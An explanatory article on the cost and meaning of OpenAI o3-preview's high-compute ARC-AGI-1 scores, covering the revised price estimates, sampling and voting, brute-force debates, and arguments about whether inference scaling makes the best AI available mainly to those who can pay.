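# OpenAI o3's high-compute ARC-AGI results and whether AI capability can be bought

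## What did o3 score on ARC-AGI, and what did it cost?

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On 20 December 2024, some months before OpenAI released o3, the ARC Prize Foundation announced an early version's results on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that people find easy and that language models had until then mostly failed. François Chollet, who introduced the puzzles in 2019, set up the nonprofit foundation with Mike Knoop in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with a modest amount of computing power and 87.5% with about 172 times as much. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%.

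The argument about money started with the chart published alongside the announcement, which showed cost per puzzle on the horizontal axis. The same model had done better on the same puzzles because far more money was spent on running it, apparently thousands of dollars per puzzle. If AI continued to work this way, the quality of an answer would depend partly on how much the person asking could pay. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, complained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that o3 was costing about $3,000 to do what an untrained person would do for $3. How serious these concerns are depends partly on the run's actual cost, and the published estimate has since risen tenfold and then fallen most of the way back.

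### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of grids, usually about three, according to ARC Prize. A grid can be as large as 30 cells by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer that rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's guide to the format explains that an answer counts only if every cell is right in colour and position, though the solver may submit two answers. Language models receive the grids as lists of digits instead of the colours people see.

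Even at the higher level of computing power, o3 failed, for example, a puzzle that Willison (2024) highlighted on his blog in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. The grid contains some single blue squares and some rectangles. The only rule is to draw a line between the blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that the line crosses.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't get far by memorising old puzzles, but it still matters which puzzles a score comes from. ARC Prize publishes an easy training set and a harder evaluation set of 400 puzzles. It holds back another 100, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models. The set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers to run the test, and it accepts that some may leak over time. The published puzzles and their solutions are on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents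 go into the training data of many language models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 21% on the public evaluation set and 14% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. ARC Prize wasn't sure whether the gap came from leakage or from the public puzzles being easier. Either way, the semi-private scores are more reliable, and the headlines used those.

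### The December 2024 test

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word for OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* Companies charge by the token. The more tokens a model writes, the more inference compute it uses, which is the computing power needed to run a trained model rather than to train it. A model can use more by writing at greater length, or by attempting the same problem many times and then settling on one answer. Each complete attempt is called a sample.

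At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the test with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024. The token figures below are ARC Prize's totals divided by the number of puzzles.

| Puzzles | Run | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | low-compute | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | high-compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 |
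| 400 public | low-compute | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | not given |
| 400 public | high-compute | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | not given |

Dividing total tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both semi-private runs. The high-compute run therefore used more tokens because it took about 170 times as many samples, with the same average amount of reasoning in each. Ord (2025) equates this to some 137 pages per attempt and, in the high-compute run, 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The time per puzzle grew only about elevenfold, presumably because many of the samples ran in parallel.

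The public runs don't fit this pattern. Their samples average about 46,000 tokens in the low-compute run and 23,000 in the high-compute run, so the high-compute run used about 86 times as many tokens, not 172 times. ARC Prize's report has no explanation for the difference, which affects one widely read estimate of the cost.

ARC Prize's labels are also easy to read backwards. In its table, "high" efficiency means 6 samples and "low" efficiency means 1,024, because the 6-sample run gets more correct answers per dollar. Most journalists labeled the runs by compute instead, so "o3 high" in news reports usually means the expensive run. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model, and its low, medium and high reasoning settings correspond to neither run. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which calls the December version o3-preview, the released model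 scored 41% on low and 53% on medium. OpenAI had indicated that the product would not offer the level of compute used for the December scores.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which is why charts of the time label the model "tuned". Ord's thread gives this as 75% of the public *test* set, which would be much more damaging, since the model would then have seen many of the 400 public puzzles in advance. ARC Prize's December report clearly says it was the training set, though its April 2025 article says less precisely "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Training on those easier puzzles doesn't give away the answers to the harder ones, but it surely helps a model look for the right kind of rule. How much it helped is unknown, because OpenAI shared no further details and ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without that training when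 it published the scores.

### Three estimates of the cost

ARC Prize's dollar figures are estimates of what a customer would have paid, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per token. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model had no price, and ARC Prize had to use the price of another OpenAI model instead. It has used three different models' prices so far.

The December 2024 figures work out at $60 per million tokens, the output price listed on the page for OpenAI's *o1*, the reasoning model that came before o3. On 20 March 2025, OpenAI began selling o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power on each request, at ten times that price. *Have Some Spare Cash?* (Crouse, 2025) and the page for OpenAI's *o1-pro* both list it at $600 per million output tokens. Four days later, ARC Prize repriced o3-preview to match. Knoop said in a TechCrunch story, which BusinessGhana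 reprinted, that o1-pro seemed the closer comparison "due to amount of test-time compute used", but that it was still only a proxy. In December 2025, ARC Prize revised the figures again, using the $80 per million listed on the page for OpenAI's *o3-pro*, the version of the released o3 that uses more computing power.

For the semi-private set the sums are short. The low-compute run took 0.335 million tokens per puzzle and the high-compute run took 57 million.

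| Estimate | Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run, per puzzle | High-compute run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The test was the same in every row, but the full high-compute run on those 100 puzzles would have cost $342,000, $3.4 million, or $456,000, depending on which product's prices one uses.

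ARC Prize did not publish the high-compute figure in the December 2024 row at the time. Its table left the cost blank, noting that pricing was still to be decided and that the run had used roughly 172 times the compute of the low-compute one. Readers made their own estimates. Willison multiplied the $6,677 that ARC Prize gave for the low-compute run on the public set by 172 and got $1,148,444. That method works well enough for the semi-private set (172 times $20 is $3,440), but it overestimates the public set's cost by a factor of two because the high-compute run's samples were shorter. Its 9.5 billion tokens at $60 per million come to $570,000. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter article from the day of the announcement, estimated about $5,000 a puzzle by reading the chart by eye and rounding up.

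The $30,000 figure that circulated in the spring of 2025 was derived in a similarly imprecise way. Commentators had been rounding the first estimate to $3,000, and after the March revision they multiplied that by ten. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* used a starting figure of $3,400, which should have given $34,000.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, uses the latest estimates of o3's cost, $26 and $4,560 a puzzle. It compares the higher figure with GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model that scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, and reports a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. With the March 2025 price for o3, the improvement would have been nearly 3,000-fold.

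One row of ARC Prize's current table appears not to have been updated in the last revision. It lists the low-compute run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 a puzzle. But that run used 111 million tokens, which would cost about $8,900, or $22 a puzzle, at the $80 per million that fits the other three rows. The $66,772 figure matches o1-pro's price of $600 per million, and it is ten times the figure Willison copied in December 2024. As it stands, the table makes the public run look 25 times as expensive as the semi-private one, for four times as many puzzles.

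### What a list price leaves out

Even a correct list price doesn't show what o3 cost OpenAI to run, because a company can sell well above a model's running cost, or below it for a while to win customers. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize works from public retail rates, not from a provider's margins or its own costs. When Sherwood News asked in 2025, OpenAI had not released what it spent on hardware and electricity to produce 5.7 billion tokens over those 100 puzzles.

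The highest estimate may also count some of the work twice. Interconnects relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro runs several attempts in parallel and returns the most common answer. If OpenAI set the high price per token to cover attempts that the customer never sees, the March 2025 estimate counted the parallel work once in the price and again in the token total, which already includes all 1,024 samples. This is conjecture, since OpenAI has not explained its pricing in that much detail. It would apply to o3-pro's price too, if that model works the same way. The ordinary released o3 costs a tenth as much as o3-pro for input. If the output prices have the same ratio, using o3's price would put the high-compute run at around $460 a puzzle. That figure may not be right either, since the released o3 is a different model, but it is no less defensible than some of the figures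 reported in the news.

ARC Prize reported paying people roughly $5 a puzzle. The low-compute run cost four times that on the December 2024 estimate, 40 times at the March 2025 price, and a little over five times on the current estimate. The high-compute run cost between about 700 and 7,000 times the human rate, with the current estimate near 900. (Ord's $3 makes all of these ratios larger.) The $5 is also a market price, and a poor measure of the resources a person uses, since ARC Prize put the energy at "mere cents". Still, even on the lowest of the three estimates, hiring people would have been a cheaper way to get these puzzles solved in December 2024.

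### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize caps spending on each public leaderboard entry at $10,000. In 2024, it said it limited computing power because otherwise someone could solve ARC-AGI by brute force, searching through possible programs until one fitted, and learn nothing about intelligence. The leaderboard is separate from the foundation's prize competition, which has tighter compute limits, bans internet access and requires the winning solution to be open source. Neither o3-preview run competed for the prize money.

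The $10,000 limit applies to a whole run. The 2024 rule, which Interconnects quotes, allowed $10,000 to solve all 500 puzzles (400 public and 100 semi-private), an average of $20 each. ARC Prize's current policy sets a cap of $10,000 "per run", and the note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits the chart to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Ord mistakenly took the limit as per task, and so concluded that the high-compute run disappeared from the leaderboard chart in March 2025 because its cost had just risen from $3,000 to $30,000 a puzzle, above the limit. The run had been over the limit from the first day, by a factor of more than thirty on the semi-private puzzles alone.

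Whether the low-compute run met the cost limit depends on the price and the rule used. At the December 2024 price, it cost about $8,700 for all 500 puzzles, and ARC Prize gave it first place on the leaderboard. At o1-pro's price, the semi-private puzzles alone came to $20,100, twice the limit, yet ARC Prize kept the result on its chart with the label "preview". At o3-pro's price, the 500 puzzles come to about $11,600, slightly over the 2024 limit. The current rule applies the cap only to the semi-private run, which is well under it at $2,680.

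## What did the extra spending buy?

The high-compute run solved about 12 more of the 100 semi-private puzzles than the low-compute run did. At o3-pro's price, the most recent price ARC Prize has used, the high-compute run cost $456,000 and the low-compute run cost $2,680. Each extra puzzle therefore cost about $38,000, compared with about $35 for each puzzle the low-compute run solved. The earlier prices give $29,000 and $288,000 per extra puzzle.

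Using 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. The point gain understates the improvement because there weren't many points left to gain. The extra samples nearly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The result was similar on the public set, where 86 times as many tokens cut the failure rate from 17.2% to 8.5%, at about $21,600 per extra puzzle solved.

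ARC Prize reported no scores between 6 and 1,024 samples, though, so the score may have climbed steadily or stopped rising after the first 50. The set also had only 100 tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has long studied these puzzles, argues in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that this is too few for strong conclusions.

### From 1,024 samples to one answer

ARC Prize's report does not explain how OpenAI got from 1,024 samples to the answer it submitted. The usual guess is a majority vote, in which the model attempts the puzzle 1,024 times independently and the most common grid is submitted. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, inferred this partly from OpenAI's charts for o1, where the shaded part of each bar showed the majority vote of 64 samples. Mitchell understood the procedure the same way.

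OpenAI probably chose its ARC-AGI answers by a vote, but it did not always use that method. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a test of o3 on six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. As in the high-compute ARC-AGI run, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem, but it submitted the 50 that had used the most computing power. Those submissions scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. That rule suits a contest that allows 50 submissions per problem, but ARC-AGI-1 allows only two.

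The selection rule matters because it limits how much extra samples can help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran language models up to 10,000 times on the same problems. On a set of maths problems, a small model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Without a way to check the answers, the best of the selection methods they tried, which included voting, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting stopped improving at around 100 samples.

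A vote picks the model's most common answer, and once that answer is clear, further samples don't change it. Suppose o3 produces the right grid in 20% of its attempts and never produces the same wrong grid twice. With six samples, the right grid gets the two or more votes it needs to win outright only about a third of the time. With 1,024, it gets around 200 votes and wins. But if o3 finds the right grid once in 1,024 attempts, or makes the same mistake more often than it gets the puzzle right, a vote won't help, however much OpenAI spends. If OpenAI did use a vote, the extra money mostly made o3 more reliable on puzzles it could already solve some of the time.

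The extra spending may also have bought far more samples than necessary. If voting stopped improving o3's score after 100 samples, OpenAI could have had the same score for about $450 a puzzle instead of $4,560. This is conjecture, since Brown and colleagues tested much weaker models on a different kind of problem.

### Ord's argument about the charts

Ord's January 2025 essay for Forethought is about the horizontal axis. OpenAI's charts for o1, and ARC Prize's for o3, show cost on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same amount. Ord calls these log-x charts. A straight line on one looks like steady progress, but it means that

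score = a + b × log₁₀(cost), and therefore cost = 10^((score − a) / b).

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in cost, so steady gains in score require exponentially rising costs. *b* is about 5 between the two o3-preview runs. If the line continued, a score of about 93% would cost $45,600 a puzzle, ten times as much as the more expensive run, and 98% would cost $456,000. The line can't continue for long because scores can't exceed 100%. Ord expects an S-curve that looks straight only in the middle.

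Ord then points out that brute force produces the same shape. He cites Brown and colleagues, whose coverage curves are also nearly straight on a log-x chart over most of their rise. In one of their tests, a model that fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs in one attempt fixed 56% in 250 attempts, with no improvement to the model. A rising line on such a chart is therefore not evidence of clever reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had made the same point about o1. Ord doesn't conclude that o1 and o3 are brute force, since refined methods can also require exponentially more compute, and he guessed that o1 does better than brute force.

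His last step concerns the comparison between o1 and o3-preview. ARC Prize never tested the two at the same cost, but many people read the December chart as showing a jump from 32%, o1's best score, to 88% in three months. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which uses the original price for o3-preview and has slightly different scores for o1.

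| System | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 7,000 | $0.43 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium | 13,000 | $0.79 | 31% |
| o1, high | 22,000 | $1.31 | 35% |
| o3-preview, low-compute run | 335,000 | $20 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, high-compute run | 57 million | $3,400 | 87.5% |

Even the low-compute run used 15 times as many tokens as o1 did on its highest setting. The jump from 32% to 88% therefore combines the effects of a better model, more spending, and OpenAI's use of ARC puzzles in training. Ord thought that o3 was probably better than o1 at the same cost, but that the public data were only weak evidence of this.

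### Was o3 better than o1 for the money?

By April 2025 Ord was less impressed. ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the low-compute run from $20 to about $200 a puzzle, and Ord (2025) wrote that o3 was now "barely above the o1 trend". He thought training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. He also called the high-compute run preposterous for puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

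The criticism of the high-compute run seems fair, but the case for downgrading o3 relative to o1 now looks weaker. The downgrade came from a change in the assumed price, not from a new measurement of o3. The December 2025 revision lowered the low-compute cost estimate to $27, close to the original figure. By Ord's method, that restores his January view that o3 looks better than o1 for the money, though without much certainty.

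The o1 results also cover too narrow a range of costs to support either conclusion. A straight line fitted to the three o1 results in the table rises by about 30 points per tenfold increase in cost. It predicts 76% at $27, matching o3-preview's score, but an impossible 102% at $200. In the December chart, o1's scores ran from 25% to 32%. A line between those scores at the same costs predicts only 51% at $27 and 64% at $200, and o3-preview scored higher than that at both costs. Small changes in o1's scores reverse the conclusion because the line is extrapolated from $1.31 to at least 20 times that cost.

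The evidence from the more expensive o1-pro is mixed on whether o1 kept improving when people paid more for it. Knoop put o1-pro's score at roughly 50% in a list that Interconnects reproduced in December 2024. But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper introducing a harder version of the test, gives o1-pro 23.3% on its low setting, barely above o1's 20.5%. The 23.3% figure probably deserves more weight because it is more precise and comes with a stated setting. It suggests that o1 was nearing its limit. ARC Prize later observed that models relying on a single chain of reasoning tend to score around 30% on these puzzles.

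Ord's essay lists a higher ceiling among the results that would count as substantial progress on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, unlike reaching the same scores more cheaply. o3-preview probably meets that standard, but its training on ARC puzzles makes it hard to be sure.

### Brute force or a better model?

In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, Chollet wrote that o3's result was not just brute force, and that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced it.

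Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes an experiment that comes close to testing Chollet's remark. He had GPT-4o write around 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. He ran the programs on the example grids, kept those that reproduced every example, and took a vote among them. This solved 50% of a sample of the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o alone. So compute took a GPT-4 model much further than the remark suggests, though six days of work on the prompts and a step in which GPT-4o corrected its most promising programs also helped.

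Greenblatt's method wouldn't have gone much further at a reasonable cost. He gained about 3 points each time he doubled the number of programs, and he estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million programs per puzzle. ARC Prize thought that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million. By contrast, o3-preview scored 82.8% on the public set with six samples. Chollet's claim was right in practice, though it is too strong as a statement about what compute could ever do.

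In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) take the opposite view, that o3 got its score by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. They argue that ARC puzzles are unusually open to this approach because a small set of operations can express every rule, and a solver can test any candidate rule on the examples before answering. Most real problems don't allow that. Their argument is a good reason not to read too much into the benchmark, but it isn't direct evidence of how o3 works, which they could not observe. It is hard to call six samples massive trial and error, though a single sample of 56,000 tokens has room to test many rules. Mitchell, who had used the phrase "brute-force" herself, decided that "heuristic search" was more accurate, since the language model generates its candidates intelligently.

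Chollet suggested, in what he labelled as speculation, that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning while a second model judges which are promising, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game. He thought this explained why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. But 1,024 separate samples of about 56,000 tokens each account for all 57 million tokens without any such search. Lambert made a similar calculation and found no evidence beyond hearsay that OpenAI had added a search.

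According to Lambert, OpenAI employees described o3 as simply a language model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* supports this description. It attributes o3's improvement over o1 to more reinforcement learning, and reports that o3 learned useful habits during this training, such as writing a slow, simple program to check a faster one. OpenAI's account could be incomplete, but it is consistent with the token counts and doesn't require an undisclosed mechanism. It also doesn't contradict Chollet's main point, since on this account most of the improvement came from changes to the model before anyone ran it on a puzzle.

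The high-compute run scored 87.5%, about 56 points above o1's 32%. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 accounts for about 12 of those points. The other 44 or so came with the low-compute run, and they reflect the combined effect of a better model, training on ARC puzzles, and about 15 times o1's spending.

OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC puzzles. The model still scored 53% on the medium setting, even though ARC Prize counted seven missing answers as wrong. Ord calculated that this was 22 points above o1, or about half of o3-preview's gain in the low-compute run. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI also tuned the released model for chat. But it suggests that a large part of the improvement needed neither direct training on the puzzles nor thousands of dollars per puzzle. The $453,000 bought a modest gain over a model that was already much better than o1.

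## Why did commentators expect better answers to go to those who pay more?

The high-compute run was poor value, but several commentators were struck that spending more had improved the score at all. They reasoned that a model gives better answers when it uses more inference compute and that buyers choose how much compute to pay for, so buyers with more money can get better answers from the same model.

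OpenAI agreed with the first step. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, thought the most important news about o3 was that there were now ways to turn computing power at the time of use into better performance. OpenAI also sold products on that basis. Two weeks before it announced o3, it launched a $200 monthly plan that included o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder" (*Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, 2024). OpenAI described o3-pro in much the same way when it released that model in June 2025 (Willison, 2025).

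Unlike with inference, a company pays for a training run once, and everyone who uses the model gets the improvement. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee longer to do a job. A client who pays for 1,000 minutes' work on a report should get a better one than a client who pays for ten. More training also raises the cost of answering hard and easy questions alike, while extra inference can be reserved for questions where it helps. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep maths problem and nothing extra on an easy question.

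### From Coca-Cola to lawyers

In December 2024, the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield wrote that o1 and o3 had ended the period when everyone, "from Musk to me", could use the same quality of AI model. Elon Musk can't buy an iPhone, a search engine or a spreadsheet 100 times better than anyone else's, but Belfield thought he could buy legal, medical and financial services that were. Belfield argued that AI had become like those services, and he expected wealth and power to become more concentrated as a result.

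Ord made a similar case in February 2025. For a while, anyone could buy the best AI assistance available for less than a dollar a day. This reminded him of Andy Warhol's remark about Coca-Cola that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". Ord thought scaling up inference would end this equal access.

Ord's evidence was that OpenAI charged $200 a month, instead of $20, for the version that used the most inference compute. He cites the o3 chart elsewhere in the essay to show how far inference can be scaled up, as part of a discussion of laws that regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and was still improving. Ord's argument about access therefore doesn't depend on whether a puzzle cost $3,000 or $34,000.

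The subscription price is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the $200 plan also included unlimited use of the ordinary o1, so some of the extra $180 paid for more answers instead of better ones. The price gap also doesn't measure how much better the answers were, though OpenAI reported that outside testers found pro mode's answers more reliably accurate and comprehensive.

Ord (2025) revised the essay that October for GovAI, a research organisation, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. The passage on access no longer mentions Warhol but still relies on the tenfold price gap. Ord is more cautious about the technology in this version, noting that gains from extra inference often level off after a few factors of ten, which limits what a rich user can buy. He is no more cautious about access, and states without qualification that the era of similar AI services for all users is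 over. OpenAI had by then been offering the released o3 to $20 subscribers for six months, which should have counted as some evidence against that claim.

Inference costs also affect what companies can afford to give away. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so a company can offer everyone the same program. The Economist argued in early 2025 that reasoning models were ending this near-zero marginal cost, and Ord expected the same change to upset the AI companies' business model. If every good answer costs real money, a company has to charge for good answers or ration them. Lambert disagreed about everyday use. In Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies*, he expected the cost of an average ChatGPT query to fall close to zero and advertising to make the service profitable. Both views could be right, because the average cost can be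 low even if a few queries are very expensive.

Free models would not restore equality either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but if it needs a great deal of inference to do well, the user has to supply the computing power. Ord called this "bring your own compute". In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht likewise argued that a government that had planned to import models instead of training them would still need large data centres to get good results from them.

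Leicht was undecided about whether unequal access was a serious problem, which he thought depended on how far the affordable models trailed the best ones. But he expected the political effect to be large either way, because the prices alone would make it look as if a rich tech elite was keeping the best AI for itself while planning to automate everyone else's job. Interest groups that feared losing work to AI would have a strong incentive to spread that story. Leicht advised people worried about AI safety not to join in, since disputes over inequality tend to become entrenched and could split their coalition.

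### How much better is the expensive answer?

On the day of the o3 announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the ability to get "marginally more performance for exponentially more money" would be truly strange. This supports Belfield's premise but weakens his conclusion, because if the improvement is only marginal, the rich will pay a lot for an advantage most people wouldn't notice.

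Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pressed this objection by questioning Belfield's comparison with doctors and lawyers. He argued that Musk can pay 100 times as much for medical or financial services but get a result that is perhaps 10% better, maybe 25%, and quite possibly worse. These figures are guesses about human professionals, not AI. Mowshowitz also imagined an iPhone that became modestly better each time its price rose tenfold. He predicted that a number of rich people would pay $10,000 or $100,000 for one, a few would pay millions, and hardly anyone else would care.

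Ord's February essay contains a rule of thumb that allows a rough estimate for AI:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and "training" here means pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage. Spending ten times as much on inference adds 0.7 to the total, equivalent to about five times as much pre-training compute. Spending 100 times as much adds 1.4, equivalent to about 25 times as much. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly 100 times more compute. To get one such step ahead of everyone else through inference alone, a buyer would have to spend about 700 times as much on every question.

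That is a steep price, but being a generation ahead would be worth far more than 10%. The estimate is crude and fails once extra inference stops helping, but it suggests that the tenfold gap between OpenAI's subscriptions was too small to create separate classes of AI user, even if all the extra money went on inference. Very large spending could create them on tasks where extra inference helps. Ord expected the largest gains on work with checkable answers, such as maths and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

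A small advantage can also decide a contest. Slightly better legal advice, for example, can be enough to win a case. Mowshowitz accepted that relative access to intelligence was important, but his iPhone comparison doesn't account for it, because having a nicer phone than the other side doesn't help anyone win a lawsuit.

### A larger pie and a wider gap

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thought the worry about inequality was misplaced. He argued that AI would expand opportunity by doing things that other people now charge far more to do. He added that individuals don't have the same demand for intelligence as corporations, and that he was less interested in the gap between rich and poor than in poverty and opportunity. Mowshowitz likewise thought that most people would rarely want an o3 query, since cheaper models already handled most of what they asked. He also pointed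 out that access to human experts is far more unequal than access to AI.

A commentator posting as Simeon replied that o3 could increase both total wealth and inequality. He wrote that even a million dollars won't get anyone a better iPhone, but more capital does buy more intelligence.

Krier and Simeon don't really contradict each other. Krier was mostly asking whether access improves for everyone, and there is a strong case that it does. Someone who could never afford a lawyer is better off with a $20 model, even if a bank has a better one. Belfield's argument is compatible with this.

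Simeon asked whether the gap widens, and the answer depends on what today's AI market is compared with. The gap is wider than it was when $20 bought the best model on sale, because OpenAI then offered something better for $200. AI may well narrow the gap relative to the market for human experts, as Mowshowitz argued, but that comparison assumes that AI replaces the experts. If rich people use the best AI alongside their lawyers and doctors, they gain a new advantage in addition to the one they already had.

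Krier's point about demand supports Belfield's argument, which was largely about companies. Belfield argued that rich companies can afford to hire more good people, but recruiting takes time, and even a competent startup struggles to take on many people quickly. Buying inference would let a company add talent simply by spending more. If individuals seldom have a question worth $3,000 and companies often do, most of the expensive answers will go to companies.

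Stratechery's *AI's Uneven Arrival* (January 2025) agrees that companies will pay for inference according to what a task is worth. But it predicts that large, successful companies may benefit less in the short term, because so much of their work depends on experience that nobody has written down. It compares this to targeted advertising on Facebook. Procter & Gamble, the world's biggest advertiser, tried it and pulled back, while millions of small advertisers built their businesses on it. The article expects new firms to be the main customers for AI that can complete whole tasks. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar similarly expects individuals and small businesses to gain capabilities that only much larger organisations used to have, a prediction in which OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest.

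Ord was most concerned about uses outside the market. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI company might run its own model with a million times the usual inference on some important piece of work, or that its government might want to. Many existing rules and voluntary commitments apply to released models, so outsiders might never find out about such use. He wanted governments to require more transparency about what the leading internal models can do. The high-compute run is a better example of this concern than of the one about rich customers, because OpenAI never offered that setting for sale.

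### The forecasts and the prices

In early 2025, some commentators expected OpenAI to charge $2,000 a month for the full o3, and the press reported that it planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and included it in its $20-a-month plan, with a limit on the number of messages. That was a hundredth of the $2,000 forecast, though the released model was different from o3-preview.

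By late 2026, the leading companies' individual plans had settled into a fairly similar pattern.

| Company | A basic paid plan | Cheapest plan including the top models | Most expensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20 | $100 (Pro models) | $500 |
| Anthropic | $20 | $100 (Fable) | $200 |
| Google | $4.99 | $100 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | $200 |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and Monitor's *ChatGPT bo stal do 500 dolarjev na mesec*, a Slovene report on the new $500 plan. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists the Claude plans. *Google AI Plus Just Got A Welcomed Upgrade* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Google cut the price of its basic plan from $7.99 in June, and *Google AI Ultra now includes YouTube Premium Family at no extra cost* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the price of Google's top plan.

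Belfield and Ord were right that a $20 subscription would stop including the best of everything. Forecasts of monthly prices in the thousands were wrong for individual plans, the most expensive of which costs $500. Companies can still spend $20,000 a month by paying per token, and some surely do, but they are paying for a large volume of work rather than access to an exclusive tier.

Most of the difference in quality is now between the $20 and $100 plans. Paying more than that mainly buys speed and volume. All three of OpenAI's Pro plans include its Pro models, and the $500 plan adds the largest allowance and a faster mode, which Monitor puts at up to 300 tokens a second. For one of its models, OpenAI offered up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price "with no change in intelligence". The larger plans offer no volume discount. Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans allow five and ten times as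 much use as its $20 plan, and OpenAI's $200 plan, which used to allow 20 times as much as its $20 plan, now allows ten.

These tiers are only partial evidence for the mechanism that Belfield and Ord described. In December 2024, $200 subscribers got more thinking time on o1, which $20 subscribers could also use, but Fable and Gemini 4 Carbon are different models from those in the cheaper plans. Better training reaches every user of a model at once, as the argument assumes, though the company still decides who can use the model.

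Anthropic kept changing its plans for Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, in July 2026. On 7 July, Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that the company planned to remove the model from its subscriptions the next day and charge for each use. Sood (2026) wrote in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that Anthropic extended free access several times before it decided to include the model in its $100 Max plan and have $20 subscribers pay with credits. The company attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand.

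Money has not always been enough to get access, either. OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers for nearly three weeks in September 2026 because of strong demand for GPT-6 Astra, according to *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). Shortly after Fable 5 first came out, the US government blocked people in other countries from using it, citing national security. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders two weeks before anyone could pay for it.

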